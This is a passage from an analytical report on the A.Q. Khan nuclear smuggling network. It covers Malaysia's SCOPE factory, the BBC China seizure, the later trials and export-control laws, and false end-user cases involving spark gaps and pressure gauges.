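One invoice from June 2002, addressed to Tinner at SCOPE, covers preforms for the P-2 and high-strength aluminium tubes for the rotor, or spinning cylinder, of the older P-1. The institute notes that such tubes are on dual-use control lists and usually need a licence, which contradicts both Bikar and the police. It published nothing to show whether anyone had applied for one. Bikar's managing director had called export control one of the group's top priorities. Checking each alloy against a control list would have cleared the other 300 tonnes, but it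 should have caught these tubes.

The institute also says that a Malaysian company near SCOPE made the P-1 rotors. The police had stressed that SCOPE could not make rotating parts, which may well be true, but they did not mention a neighbouring firm that could. Dawn's *Khan network supplied N-parts made in Europe, Southeast Asia*, a summary of an earlier report by the institute, says the rotors were for the 200 P-1 machines that Libya bought as parts. But the IAEA says those parts arrived in 1997, five years before the invoice, so the tubes may have been replacements or meant for a later batch.

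A delivery note from November 2001 names Urs Tinner as the contact at Prisma Wibawa, five months before the police say he was appointed full-time. It covers preforms for P-2 motor housings, which Prisma Wibawa had bought and sent to a Swiss company, Kirag, for finishing, without the metal ever going to Malaysia. A manager who saw this note would have had to explain why a factory making oil and gas parts for Dubai was buying metal for another company to machine in Switzerland.

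In March 2002 Heise asked a Swiss broker for a discount because about 20 per cent of a delivery of tubes, originally from Russia, was of poor quality. The complaint shows that somebody at SCOPE inspected the metal carefully. SCOPE had sent Heise drawings of 15 of the tubes at Tinner's request. With both the orders and these drawings, Bikar saw more of the set than a machinist at SCOPE did, although a metal trader would not necessarily know what the set was for.

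### The consignees in Dubai

According to the Taipei Times (2004), Scomi's executives said that Tahir had claimed to represent Gulf Technical Industries (GTI) and that they had never heard of his own firm, SMB Computer. The contract was with GTI, but all four shipments that the police counted, the last in August 2003, went to Aryash Trading.

The August 2002 delivery to Desert Electrical Equipment Factory raises that count to at least five consignments, and it came four months before the supposed first one. The police did not explain the discrepancy. The August goods may have been samples, or SCOPE's records of the order may have been incomplete.

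A change of delivery address is not suspicious in itself, because customers sometimes ask a factory to deliver to a warehouse or a sister company. But this instruction came from SCOPE's own consultant, and the new recipient was an electrical company with no obvious use for oilfield parts. A shipping clerk could have asked GTI to confirm the change in writing. The police do not say whether anyone did, or which company paid SCOPE. Knowing who paid would have helped the police test whether GTI was the real customer or only a name on the contract.

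The police found no document showing that SCOPE had sent anything to Libya, and they concluded that only Tahir and Tinner knew about the onward voyage. The police did not mention an end-user certificate, and SCOPE may never have needed one. Its factory manager, Che Lokman Che Omar, said the parts needed no special export permit and went through normal customs procedures.

### The parts in the crates

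The police listed the SCOPE components found in the five containers from the BBC China:

| Part, as the police named it | Pieces |
|---|---|
| Casing | 2,208 |
| Molecular pump | 2,208 |
| Top spacer | 608 |
| Positioner | 10,549 |
| Top end | 1,680 |
| Crash ring | 2,208 |
| Stationary tube | 1,056 |
| Clamp holder | 400 |
| Flange | 4,525 |
| Total | 25,442 |

Each centrifuge needs one outer casing, so the 2,208 casings would have covered about 22 per cent of Libya's order for 10,000 machines. Two other parts also came in lots of 2,208. Matching quantities suggest parts made for the same number of machines, and a customs officer could notice the match on a packing list without knowing what the machine was. The other quantities did not match. There were only 608 top spacers, for example, so the crates held part of a production run, not complete sets.

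Albright and Hinderstein put SCOPE's share at 15 per cent of the million or so parts in the order, or roughly 150,000 pieces, which is plausible for 14 types of part and 10,000 machines. The seized parts were therefore about a sixth of what SCOPE had agreed to make. The police did not say how many pieces the factory had produced. P-2 parts began reaching Libya in large numbers in late 2002, when SCOPE recorded its first shipment to Aryash, so some of the pieces that were not seized had probably reached Libya.

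The police also gave each item a part number, ranging from 4 to 77. If Tinner's drawings carried the same numbers, the staff could have worked out that their 14 components belonged to a much larger assembly. Oil equipment has large assemblies too, so they could not have identified a centrifuge from the numbers.

### What each party could see

| Party | What it could see | What it lacked |
|---|---|---|
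| Factory staff | One drawing at a time, and Tinner's habit of removing them | The assembled machine, and files to compare later |
| Managers | All 14 parts, the quantities, the contract and the recipients in Dubai | A written statement of use, by the company's account |
| Bikar, the metal supplier | Sizes and quantities of the preforms, and a delivery to Switzerland | Any statement of use, by its own account |
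| Customs | Aluminium parts going to trading companies in Dubai | A licensing rule that covered them |
| Atomic Energy Licensing Board | Nothing before the seizure, then photographs of the seized parts | The rest of the machine |

The licensing board had told the police that it could not identify the parts without seeing more of the assembly, and its experts added that nobody should make assumptions about the parts without knowing that a secret network was supplying Libya. This answer is fair for the photographs, and Malaysia had no enrichment industry in which the experts could have handled such parts. It is less convincing for the whole list. A molecular pump, for example, is used in high-vacuum equipment, which is an unusual order for an oilfield. But the investigators may have supplied that name, and Tinner's drawings may have called the part something else.

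The board's answer also concerned only what an outsider could tell from the finished goods. Even without recognising a centrifuge, SCOPE's managers could have asked Tahir what machine used 10,000 identical casings, who would assemble it, and why the deliveries went to companies other than GTI. They knew more about the customer than any other party did, and no one else in Malaysia could have refused the order.

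### Whether SCOPE broke the law

The police concluded that SCOPE had broken no law, and they were probably right under Malaysian law. The Atomic Energy Licensing Act had no provision covering such components, and a Scomi spokeswoman said the group had no duty to tell the government about them beyond routine customs procedures, according to The Washington Times (2004). Malaysia did not pass a law on strategic exports until 2010.

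The police's argument about the Non-Proliferation Treaty is weaker. They wrote that the treaty controls materials such as uranium but not equipment such as centrifuge components. In fact, Article III.2 also covers specially designed equipment. They would have had a better defence if they had pointed out that the duty falls on governments, so SCOPE could not have broken it, and that it is debatable whether a government "provides" goods that a private company exports without its knowledge.

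The police also tried to pass responsibility to Europe, arguing that Bikar had to report the metal to the German government if it was on a control list. But SCOPE had bought the metal from Bikar's subsidiary in Singapore, so a German official might have seen only a shipment from a parent company to its subsidiary.

### Whether SCOPE was deceived

The police had reasons to want SCOPE cleared. Kamaluddin Abdullah, the only son of Prime Minister Abdullah Ahmad Badawi, was Scomi's largest shareholder, although he had no management role. The police briefed the prime minister three days after the visit from the CIA and MI6. He ordered a transparent inquiry and later promised that the police would work "without fear or favours", but two weeks before the police published their findings, he told reporters that the parts were "generic". On 13 March, eight days before a general election, Kamaluddin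 appeared with his father and said he was relieved that the police had cleared the company, according to Dawn.

Tahir was also closer to the family than the police account suggests. OODA Loop reported that he had been a director of Kaspadu, an investment company that his wife co-owned with Kamaluddin and another businessman until shortly before the scandal. The police mentioned Tahir's Malaysian wife but not Kaspadu. The connection could explain why SCOPE's managers trusted him without checking, and it could also have discouraged the police from pressing them. It is not evidence that Kamaluddin knew what the factory was making.

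The police finding also has weaknesses. The police put the number of component types SCOPE made at 14 in one paragraph and 12 in another. They wrote that the centrifuge parts were not SCOPE's core business, although the order had brought in 80 per cent of the company's first-year turnover. They relied heavily on Tahir and quoted no statement from Tinner, the only other person said to know where the parts were going.

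Scomi's explanations differed too. On 4 February 2004 it said that GTI had never identified the intended use. Two days later Lokman told reporters, "We were told that it was for the oil and gas industry." Both statements could be true if Tahir had given the explanation in conversation and GTI had put nothing in writing. In that case SCOPE's management had no document saying what the parts were for when it accepted the order that paid for most of its first year. A Scomi spokesperson argued in Energy News Bulletin's *Scomi sullied Libyan nuclear scandal* that oil and gas machinery needs thousands of aluminium and steel components. That makes a large order unsurprising, but it doesn't explain the secrecy over the drawings or the changes of recipient.

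There is evidence on the company's side. The boxes carried SCOPE's logo all the way to Italy, which would have been an odd choice for a firm that knew it was supplying a secret weapons programme. Albright and Hinderstein, who had no reason to protect Scomi, wrote in 2005 that the factory's owners "seemed unaware" of the network's activities. The Taipei Times reported that George Tenet, then director of the CIA, described SCOPE as one of the network's largest plants. The government also had some grounds for objecting to this, since SCOPE was a small workshop that made only the stationary aluminium parts.

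The American government later reached a different conclusion about two of the company's people. The State Department's *Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2009) named Shah Hakim Shahnazim Zain, Scomi's chief executive, and Shamsul Bahrin bin Rukiban among those who had contributed to a nuclear programme "materially and with requisite knowledge". Rukiban had dealt with Bikar at SCOPE, and his name is on one of its invoices from February 2002. The notice barred both men from US government contracts but, unlike with Tahir and the Griffins, did not freeze their assets. Officials made the decision, not a court, and the notice gave no evidence for it.

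In July 2011 the State Department's *Lifting of Sanctions on Person Associated With the A.Q. Khan Nuclear Procurement* (2011) ended the sanctions on Zain without giving a reason. It did not mention Rukiban, and neither repeated nor withdrew the finding about what Zain had known. The case that Tahir and Tinner deceived the machinists is strong. The public record shows that the managers missed several good reasons to ask questions, but does not establish that they knew what the parts were for.

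## The seizure of the BBC China, the trials and the new laws

The crates that left SCOPE's factory in August 2003 passed through Malaysian customs and then Dubai without any check that could have revealed the buyer. Intelligence officers stopped them in the Mediterranean about two months later because they had followed the network for years and knew which ship to look for.

### What the agencies knew, and when

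Dutch intelligence began monitoring Khan soon after he joined FDO, and according to Laufer, American officials twice talked the Dutch out of arresting him. But the agencies were watching him as a buyer for Pakistan's bomb, and they apparently missed it when he began ordering parts to sell in the mid-1980s. By the early 1990s they suspected that Pakistan was helping Iran, and in 1995 inspectors in Iraq found a memo recording Khan's offer to Baghdad. Albright and Hinderstein argue that Washington too often put other priorities ahead of exposing him.

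By early 2000, according to the report of Britain's Iraq Inquiry, intelligence had revealed that Khan was discussing sales with several countries and was at the centre of an international network. That year American agencies learned that the network was sending centrifuge equipment to Libya, according to *Case Study*, a chapter on Libya by a commission that President Bush set up to examine American intelligence. In September 2000 Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee, which assesses intelligence for ministers, noted that the network was expanding to mass-produce centrifuge parts. By March 2002 it had concluded that Khan was running the business through associates in Dubai and had his own production in Malaysia. Tahir had signed the contract with SCOPE only three months before that assessment, and SCOPE recorded its first shipment nine months after it.

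In a speech that the White House published as *President Announces New Measures to Counter the Threat of WMD* (2004), Bush said that intelligence officers had followed the network's transactions, shadowed its members and recorded their conversations. George Tenet, then director of the CIA, often briefed only the president on the operation, according to Tobey's *Cooperation in the Libya WMD Disarmament Case* (2017), an article in the CIA's own journal that draws on interviews with nine former officials.

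Some of the information came from insiders. Friedrich Tinner told a Swiss court in 2012 that he had made the first contact with the CIA and then brought in his sons, Urs and Marco. *Closing the Tinners' Swiss Criminal Case*, by Albright and Rietz, who observed the trial, reports that the family signed a contract with Big Black River Technologies on 18 June 2003 and received a million dollars. The company was a CIA front, so the agency hid its identity much as the network did.

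The date when the family began to help is less certain. Press reports said that Urs had worked for the CIA since 2000 or 2001. Kerr (2006), summarising a book by the journalist Ron Suskind, wrote that the CIA had recruited Urs and learned of the Libyan shipment from him. Urs claimed on Swiss television in 2009 that he had tipped off the agency. An early start would help explain how the British government knew about Malaysia by March 2002, but the information could have come from someone else. The later date Friedrich gave also suited the family's plea, which covered crimes up to June 2003. Only the date of the contract, less than four months before the seizure, is documented.

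### Five containers at Taranto

American officials expected a seizure to alert Khan, so they raised the matter with Pakistan first. On 24 September 2003, at the United Nations in New York, Bush asked President Musharraf to see Tenet. The next morning Tenet told Musharraf that Khan had stolen and sold Pakistan's nuclear secrets. Tenet showed him blueprints and drawings that should have been in a vault in Islamabad, and named the countries that had bought them. Musharraf replied that he would take care of it.

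American and British officers had meanwhile followed the Malaysian parts to Dubai and watched workers load them onto the BBC China, according to the White House. After the German-owned ship passed through the Suez Canal, the German and Italian governments agreed to divert it to Taranto, in southern Italy. Tobey dates this to 3 October and the Malaysian police to 4 October, and both may be right if the ship arrived one day and officers searched it the next. RUSI's *AQ Khan Redux* (2023), a retrospective from a British defence institute, repeats an account in which American and Italian officials gave the captain the numbers of the containers to unload. American military trucks then took the five containers to a guarded warehouse.

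The Turkish consignment that Tahir described to the Royal Malaysia Police stayed on board and went on to Libya. Albright and Hinderstein blame incomplete intelligence. That fits the story of the container numbers, because officials working from a list would have left everything else on the ship. Laufer writes that a container of P-2 parts reached Libya on the BBC China in March 2004, and that Libya's leader, Muammar Qaddafi, reported it to the Americans and the IAEA. A ship searched in October should have reached Tripoli within days, so the March container may have been a separate delivery. The second Turkish consignment left Dubai two weeks after the search, while the seizure was still secret.

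The agencies used the seized parts as evidence in dealing with Pakistan and Libya. On 6 October Richard Armitage, the deputy secretary of state, took further proof to Musharraf. The next day a British officer confronted the Libyans. They had been talking secretly to Britain and the United States since March about giving up their weapons programmes but had refused to let anyone verify what they had. The Libyans said the shipment had been arranged before the talks began, by people who knew nothing of them. That may be true, since the order was years old by then. Libya let in a technical team on 19 October but still concealed much of its nuclear work. During a second visit in December it acknowledged buying uranium gas and weapon design documents, and on 19 December it publicly renounced the programme.

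John Bolton, then an under-secretary of state, said the seizure had played a major and perhaps decisive part in Libya's decision to give up its nuclear weapons programme. The commission's *Case Study* calls it a critical factor. By then, however, the talks were already seven months old, and Libya also wanted foreign investment and an end to its isolation. The seizure probably had the narrower effect of making a partial confession pointless. RUSI points out that it also gave the two governments evidence they could show without revealing their informants. Even then, their knowledge had gaps. Tenet recalled that when the CIA told the Libyans it estimated the price at $100 million, they answered that they had thought it was $200 million.

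Musharraf moved more slowly than Qaddafi. Secretary of State Colin Powell recalled calling him in early 2004 to warn that the United States would make the story public within weeks. Khan was soon in custody, and on 4 February, more than four months after Tenet showed Musharraf the blueprints, he confessed on television.

### Whether the agencies waited too long

Tenet defended the delay in his memoirs, arguing that an agency that acts on its first scrap of information removes only the top of a network, which then grows back. Khan's career gives this argument some support. Musharraf forced him to retire from the laboratory in March 2001, partly because of suspicions about his dealings abroad, but the business carried on from Dubai. Removing Khan alone would therefore not have ended the trade, and an earlier seizure might have left the agencies unable to track the workshops and the money. Musharraf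 also seems unlikely to have moved against a national hero on the fragmentary evidence available in the 1990s.

The argument against waiting is that the network kept making deliveries in the meantime. Between 2000 and early 2002 Libya received uranium gas, most of a machine shop and the weapon design documents. SCOPE's records show that three shipments went to Dubai after London knew about production in Malaysia and before the shipment that officials seized. RUSI reports that North Korea is believed to have obtained about two dozen centrifuges around 2000. Tobey, who judges the operation a success, concedes that Iran clearly benefited from the network.

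The agencies thought the danger was serious while they were waiting. An American intelligence estimate in 2001 moved the earliest date Libya could have a nuclear weapon from 2015 to 2007. Later inspections showed that 2007 was unrealistic. Analysts had assumed that Libya could use the equipment it bought. The delay did less harm in Libya than the agencies had reason to fear at the time. Swiss prosecutors said the Tinners had also altered parts so that they would not work properly, which would have reduced the risk further. But the prosecutors' evidence of cooperation began in June 2003, and the Swiss judges complained that the family would not explain or prove what its help had achieved.

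American aircraft and ships removed most of the equipment from Libya in early 2004, but a buyer can copy digital drawings and hand back the originals. Albright and Hinderstein considered the network's library of centrifuge designs and manufacturing manuals the key to its success and a possible core for a successor. Waiting was a reasonable gamble with crates of aluminium parts, which officers could follow and seize, but a much worse one with documents. The weapon design reached Libya after the agencies had infiltrated the network.

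The inaction of the 1980s and early 1990s needs a separate defence, and there is little in the record to support one. Watching Khan was useful only as long as someone intended to act on the intelligence. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, Washington needed Pakistan, and Laufer writes that this ensured there would be no meaningful sanctions.

### What happened to the defendants

In all three countries that prosecuted leading members of the network, the cases ended in guilty pleas. Pakistan and Malaysia held no trials.

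| Person | Country | Charge | Result | Time held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A.Q. Khan | Pakistan | None | Confession and presidential pardon, 2004 | Several years of house arrest |
| B.S.A. Tahir | Malaysia | None | No trial | Four years under an internal security law |
| Urs Tinner | Switzerland | Aiding a nuclear weapons programme, under the War Material Act | 50 months, 2012 | 1,536 days before trial |
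| Marco Tinner | Switzerland | Same | 41 months, 2012 | 1,237 days before trial |
| Friedrich Tinner | Switzerland | Same | Two years, suspended, 2012 | Nearly five months before trial |
| Gotthard Lerch | Germany | Breaking export-control law | Five and a half years, 2008 | About two years, before the verdict |
| Gerhard Wisser | South Africa | Breaking export controls, for Libya and Pakistan | 18 years, suspended, 2007 | Supervision, mostly at home |
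| Daniel Geiges | South Africa | Part in the same project | 13 years, suspended, 2008 | Supervision, mostly at home |

Accounts of two of the sentences differ. Albright and Rietz give Marco Tinner's as 2.4 years, but DW reported 41 months, which matches the 1,237 days in custody reported in *Court finds 3 Swiss guilty of aiding nuclear ring* (Jordans and Keaten, 2012). The shorter figure is probably an error for 3.4. For Wisser, DW's *German on Trial for Role in Global Nuclear Mafia* reported three years of correctional supervision, while Albright and Rietz describe five years, mostly of house arrest.

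Accounts of what Lerch admitted also differ. The judge said he had supplied Libya despite knowing that it was trying to build nuclear weapons, according to The Jerusalem Post's *German guilty of aiding Libya with nukes*, which put his price at 3.5 million euros. The Arms Control Association reported that the government had been unable to substantiate that he was knowingly involved in a weapons programme. DW's *Nuclear Advice* (2008) quoted the prosecutor as accepting that Lerch had helped Libya but had not belonged to Khan's network. Wisser, in his own plea the year before, had acknowledged working with both Lerch and Khan. The German verdict is a poor guide to how the network was organised, because a plea bargain records only what the two sides can agree on.

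Albright and Rietz put the number of key people in the network at 50 or more, so the table covers only a small part of it. Khan later withdrew his confession and claimed that he had followed government orders. Albright and Rietz give this claim little credibility, but no court in Pakistan tested either version, and Khan died in 2021.

### Why the punishments were light

Tahir's dealings in parts had broken no Malaysian law, so prosecutors had no obvious offence to charge him with. He was still free in Kuala Lumpur when the police published their findings in February 2004, according to Dawn's *Malaysia silent on fate of middleman* (2004). The government later detained him under a security law that did not require a trial. He spent longer in custody than most of the men whom courts convicted, without anyone having to prove a case against him. In early 2005 Malaysia had still not let the IAEA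 question him, and inspectors did so only in 2006.

Swiss prosecutors had a law under which they could bring charges. They opened their inquiry in October 2004 and filed charges in December 2011. By then the time limit had expired for prosecuting the other offences they had investigated, including money laundering, according to the Office of the Attorney General of Switzerland's *Charges filed in the Tinner case* (2011).

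Secrecy hindered the prosecution of Lerch. A court in Mannheim abandoned his first trial in 2006 after finding that the German government had withheld documents from it. At the second trial, in Stuttgart, prosecutors agreed to ask for no more than six years in exchange for a confession, although the maximum was fifteen. According to an American embassy cable published by Scoop, they did so because they had struggled throughout the investigation to get information from foreign governments.

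In 2007 the Swiss government refused to let prosecutors pursue the Tinners for working for the CIA, which Swiss law forbids. On 14 November that year it ordered the destruction of the material that investigators had seized, and officials destroyed about 900,000 files from more than 80 computer drives. The government said it wanted to keep nuclear weapon designs from spreading. This reason deserves some weight, because the files did include warhead designs and investigators feared that these could start a new network. But the destroyed material also included accounts and records of the family's dealings with the CIA, which could not help anyone build a weapon. According to Arms Control Today, a Swiss parliamentary report in 2009 described American pressure to destroy the files.

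The destruction weakened the prosecution but did not end the case, because copies survived in archives and with foreign governments, and officials searching under a secret order overlooked some of them. The judges in Bellinzona thought the agreed sentences, at about a fifth of the maximum, were too low, and they could not understand why Friedrich, whom they regarded as the ringleader, would serve no more time. But they accepted the bargain because a full trial on the remaining evidence might have collapsed. They also gave up tracing the money. The Tinners had received 25.6 million Swiss francs, 22.5 million of it from Tahir, but they told the court that they were poor, and Marco, who had kept the accounts, could not say what he had done with the money.

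The family's help to the CIA counted for less than they had hoped. The judges concluded that the Tinners had cooperated mainly from fear and because Tahir was slow to pay them. The judges also asked why the family had never reported the work to the Swiss authorities, although they admitted knowing since 1998 or 1999 that it was for a Libyan weapon. Urs and Marco spent longer in custody than any other defendant who reached a court. Albright told Jordans and Keaten that this was ironic, since they had helped the CIA.

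Countries sometimes helped one another. Swiss prosecutors sent requests to eighteen states, and evidence they passed to Germany and South Africa contributed to convictions there. But the president of the Swiss court criticised the United States for giving no legal assistance. American agencies had good reason to protect informants while the network was operating. By 2012 the network had been defunct for eight years, and the remaining reasons for silence were mostly embarrassment and possible illegal acts by CIA officers in Switzerland.

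Albright and Rietz believe the Swiss convictions will deter others. Their institute had assisted the prosecutors, so they had reason to welcome the result. But their own list of people who never faced trial is evidence against this belief. A supplier weighing the risks in 2012 could see that most participants had stayed free and that those who were caught had usually negotiated.

### The rules that followed

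Two of the responses that governments credit to the Khan affair began before the seizure, and the exposure of the network mainly gave them momentum. Bush launched the Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI), a loose arrangement under which states help one another stop weapons-related cargoes, in Kraków on 31 May 2003. He first proposed what became UN Security Council Resolution 1540 that September.

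The Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI) targets goods that have left the exporter's territory and that nobody on the route has a reason to stop. Eleven countries founded it, and about 60 had endorsed it by mid-2005. It has no headquarters and gives its members no new legal powers, so they use the ones they already have. For example, customs officers might stop a ship over an irregularity in its papers and then hold the cargo, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation explains. The United States has also signed agreements with Panama, Liberia and other countries where many ships are registered, to get permission for searches faster.

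Bush administration officials repeatedly cited the BBC China as the first great success of the Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI), but Boese found otherwise in *Key U.S. Interdiction Initiative Claim Misrepresented*. John Wolf, who had been assistant secretary of state for nonproliferation, told him that the operation was separate and came out of the earlier effort to track Khan. Tenet wrote that it had almost nothing to do with PSI. Stephen Kappes, the CIA officer who led the talks with Libya, disagreed and thought PSI was the reason the ship went into harbour. Tobey's view is the most convincing. He thinks the seizure would almost certainly have happened without PSI, but that it was easier because Germany and Italy had just promised to cooperate on such cases. Germany had already stopped a ship carrying aluminium tubes to North Korea in April 2003, a month before PSI existed.

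The Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI) would have done little to stop most of the network's other deliveries. It depends on someone knowing what is in a container, and nobody outside the deal seems to have known about the two containers sent to Iran in the 1990s. They also travelled on a ship owned by an Iranian company, and Iran would have been unlikely to let other countries search a cargo it was waiting for.

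Resolution 1540, adopted in April 2004, deals with the countries that had no law to enforce. It requires every UN member to criminalise trafficking in weapons of mass destruction by private groups and individuals, secure related materials, and maintain effective export controls. It therefore applies to Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates, which are outside the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Albright and Hinderstein expected some developing countries to resent obligations that the Security Council had imposed without negotiating a treaty, and many others to lack the staff to write and enforce the laws. Enforcement also requires licensing officials who can recognise a centrifuge casing, and the resolution could not supply them.

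The suppliers' group added its catch-all rule a month later, at a meeting in Gothenburg. Members also agreed to consider how close an item came to the listed specification and what they knew about the buyer. Officials would now have grounds to stop an order that fell just under a limit, as some of the machine tools for Libya's workshop had. Albright and Hinderstein urged the group to share approvals of key items as well as refusals, and to send both to the IAEA. Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the agency, wanted a binding treaty on export controls. Albright and Hinderstein supported the idea and suggested that the agency could check whether governments were applying their own laws.

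In 2007, three years after the resolution, the Emirates passed a federal export-control law that required a licence to re-export listed goods. An officer who recognised the contents of crates like Tahir's could now hold them if they had no licence. But officers still had to open the right crates, and Henderson's account of the unsupervised dhow harbour dates from three years after the law.

Malaysia did not pass its Strategic Trade Act until 2010. The act covers the export, transit, transshipment and brokering of strategic goods, and since 2025 the government has applied it to some AI chips. The main change for a factory like SCOPE is that managers must find out whether their products need a permit before shipping them. The law does not make centrifuge parts easier to recognise, but a permit application would have had to name an end user. The act also covers brokers like Tahir, who made nothing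 and owned no factory in Malaysia. In 2003, arranging a sale of centrifuge parts from Kuala Lumpur was not an offence.

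## False end users: spark gaps for Pakistan and pressure gauges for Iran

An export licence offers no protection if the end user named on it is false, as happened in two cases prosecuted in the United States. A trader in Cape Town named a South African hospital as the end user to buy electrical switches for a customer in Pakistan. Staff at an American company's Shanghai office named Chinese businesses to obtain pressure gauges, some of which ended up in Iran's enrichment programme. As far as anyone knows, both purchases were made outside A.Q. Khan's network. They are unusually well documented because investigators obtained the buyers' e-mails.

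### Two hundred spark gaps for a hospital

Hospitals use triggered spark gaps in lithotripters, machines that break up kidney stones, but these switches can also help detonate a nuclear weapon. In 2003 an American exporter needed a licence to send one to Pakistan, but not to send one to South Africa for medical use.

Asher Karni, an Israeli businessman in Cape Town, owned the electronics trading firm Top-Cape Technology. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *South African resident sentenced for trafficking in nuclear detonators* (2005), Humayun Khan, who headed a company in Islamabad and was not related to A.Q. Khan, approached him around 2002 about American oscilloscopes that needed a licence for export to Pakistan. Humayun Khan was the manufacturer's authorised distributor in Pakistan and knew about the licence requirement. In March 2003 Karni bought an oscilloscope from a firm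 in New York state, had it sent to Cape Town and forwarded it to Pakistan without a licence.

That June, Khan asked for spark gaps made by PerkinElmer in Salem, Massachusetts. Karni first tried the company's French sales representative, who quoted a price but told him that he needed an American licence and would have to certify that the goods would stay in South Africa and have no nuclear use. Karni forwarded the answer to Khan on 12 June and declined the order. Mother Jones' *The Middleman* (2005) quotes their next exchange. On 17 June Khan asked him to try "any other source" and offered "an end user information" for what he called a genuine medical need, and Karni answered "WILL DO" nine hours later.

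The French office had asked the right questions, which delayed the deal for five days. Karni then ordered through a broker in Secaucus, New Jersey, which gave PerkinElmer an American customer. His office told the broker that the end user was Baragwanath Hospital in Soweto, the largest public hospital in Africa. The hospital was a plausible buyer of medical equipment, but it had never bought anything from Karni, and its managers did not know him. A urologist there told Mother Jones that it had bought its first and only lithotripter in November 2004, more than a year after the order.

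The quantity was even less plausible than the name. Karni wanted 200 spark gaps, in three shipments of 66 or 67, but PerkinElmer's spokesman said customers most often asked for five or six. A spark gap in a lithotripter can fire hundreds of thousands of times, so even a hospital with several machines would need very few. It is unclear whether anyone at the manufacturer or the broker questioned the number before federal agents became involved. The broker's president said only that investigators had cleared the firm.

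The IAEA handled the same product differently in Iraq in the 1990s. Its spokesman told Mother Jones that an Iraqi hospital could get a new trigger only by sending back the used one. A seller could copy that rule at little cost, and it does not depend on anyone's signature.

In July 2003 an anonymous source told American agents that Karni was buying 200 spark gaps for Pakistan through a New Jersey broker. PerkinElmer agreed to disable them, and the agents let the order go ahead. The first 66 reached Cape Town on 6 October and Islamabad, by way of Dubai, on 21 October. Officers in South Africa and the United States searched the offices of Karni and the broker on 11 December. On 1 January 2004, less than seven months after Khan's request, agents arrested Karni when he landed in Denver for a skiing holiday.

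Seema Gahlaut, an export-control researcher at the University of Georgia, thought there was about an even chance that nobody would have found Karni's deals without the tip. The source has never come forward. Karni was fighting a former employer over his dismissal at the time, and the employer's lawyer told Mother Jones he would like to think the tip came from the employer. Karni still sent two more controlled oscilloscopes to Pakistan in August, a month after the agents first heard of him.

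Karni pleaded guilty to five charges in September 2004, and on 4 August 2005 a judge in Washington sentenced him to 36 months in prison. The sentencing guidelines recommended 87 to 108 months, but he had helped the investigators. A grand jury indicted Humayun Khan in April 2005, but the charges against him remain allegations. He told the Los Angeles Times that somebody else had ordered the goods in his name and seized them on the way. Re-exporting spark gaps was not an offence in South Africa, according to Mother Jones, although the country's law did cover the lathe that had passed through Tradefin's factory.

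### Pressure gauges and a dishonest sales office

Centrifuge plants need pressure transducers, gauges that accurately measure the pressure of the uranium gas. These gauges also have many commercial uses, but fewer than ten firms in the world make the specialised kind, according to *The Chinese Smuggler and the Iran Deal* (The Diplomat, 2016), by Ian Stewart of King's College London. With so few sellers, governments had reason to think they could control sales of the gauges. Pakistan had bought some from one of these firms, MKS Instruments of Andover, Massachusetts, through A.Q. Khan's network.

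MKS sold in China through a subsidiary, MKS Shanghai, and needed an American licence for each customer. Qiang Hu was the subsidiary's sales manager from 2008. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Charged with Illegal Export of Sensitive Technology to China* (2012) alleged that from 2007 Hu and others had thousands of gauges exported under licences that named the wrong recipients. Some licences belonged to genuine MKS customers who had not used their full allowance, and others named a front company. Export Law Blog's *PRC Citizen Arrested For Manometer Exports* (2012), which summarised a federal agent's affidavit, valued the goods that went to one alleged front, Shanghai Racy System Integration, at $4.5 million.

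The applications would have looked normal to an official at the US Commerce Department. They came from a reputable manufacturer, involved its own subsidiary and, in many cases, named a Chinese business that actually bought such gauges. According to the Wisconsin Project's *Chinese Man Convicted on Charges of Exporting U.S.-Origin Pressure Transducers to Iran*, MKS's head office filled them in from orders sent by the Shanghai staff, without knowing that the orders were false. The government also let MKS Shanghai hold some gauges in stock, which Stewart thinks was probably because of its good record on export controls.

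A call to Baragwanath Hospital would have exposed Karni, but Hu's named customers might have confirmed by phone that they existed, knew MKS and wanted gauges. An inspector would have had to ask how many gauges each had received and compare the answer with the licence. MKS also relied on its local sales staff to know the customers, the same staff who were deceiving it. Albright, Burkhard and colleagues (2020), in *Illicit Trade Networks*, consider the scheme inherently hard to detect. One of the few signs they could find afterwards was an unusual rise in the number of gauges going to Shanghai, which could also have meant that the sales team was doing well.

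Hu's motive for much of the scheme may simply have been to save time and money. In e-mails quoted in the affidavit, he explained that licences were too slow and expensive for customers who wanted only a few gauges. The affidavit did not suggest that the government would have refused the real users, except for one Hong Kong firm on an American watch list. But an office that routinely put the wrong names on its orders could also supply a buyer who would never have got a licence.

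Sihai Cheng, a Chinese trader, was such a buyer. He had been selling parts to an Iranian contact, Seyed Abolfazl Shahab Jamili, since about 2005. In February 2009 Jamili asked him for better gauges, including those made by MKS. According to Stewart, the Shanghai staff recognised that the request was sensitive and told Cheng they could not sell to him directly, but told him who could. Over the next two years Cheng ordered more than 1,000 gauges, worth over $1.8 million. He removed their American markings in Shanghai's free trade zone and then had them sent to Tehran.

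According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Extradited Chinese National Sentenced to Nine Years for Providing U.S. Goods*, Cheng supplied 1,185 gauges to Iran, and the end user was Kalaye Electric, the company responsible for Iran's centrifuge programme. In his guilty plea he admitted to 185 gauges, all in 2009, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. The larger figure comes from expert evidence at his sentencing.

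Stewart thinks the authorities probably found Cheng's network through intelligence rather than licensing, although photographs are often cited as the evidence that exposed it. The U.S. Department of Justice (2014) pointed to Iran's own publicity photographs of President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad touring the enrichment plant at Natanz, with MKS gauges visible on the centrifuges. The best-known ones date from April 2008, a year before Cheng's first shipment, so the gauges in them must have arrived some other way. Still, anyone who recognised the product could have seen from them that MKS gauges were reaching Iran, four years before anyone was arrested.

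Agents arrested Hu on 22 May 2012 at a hotel near the company's headquarters, where he was on business. The scheme had run for about five years. He pleaded guilty in October 2013 and received 34 months in July 2014. The Federal Register's *Order Denying Export Privileges*, the official notice of his conviction, refers to end users "in China and elsewhere" and does not mention Iran. The evidence for the Iranian connection therefore comes from Cheng's case. British police arrested Cheng at Heathrow in February 2014, when he flew in for a football match. A judge in Boston sentenced him in early 2016 to nine years for having "knowingly provided material support to develop a nuclear weapon". The United States had just dropped the charges against Jamili as part of a prisoner exchange with Iran. MKS cooperated and was not a target of the investigation.

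### Buying after 2004

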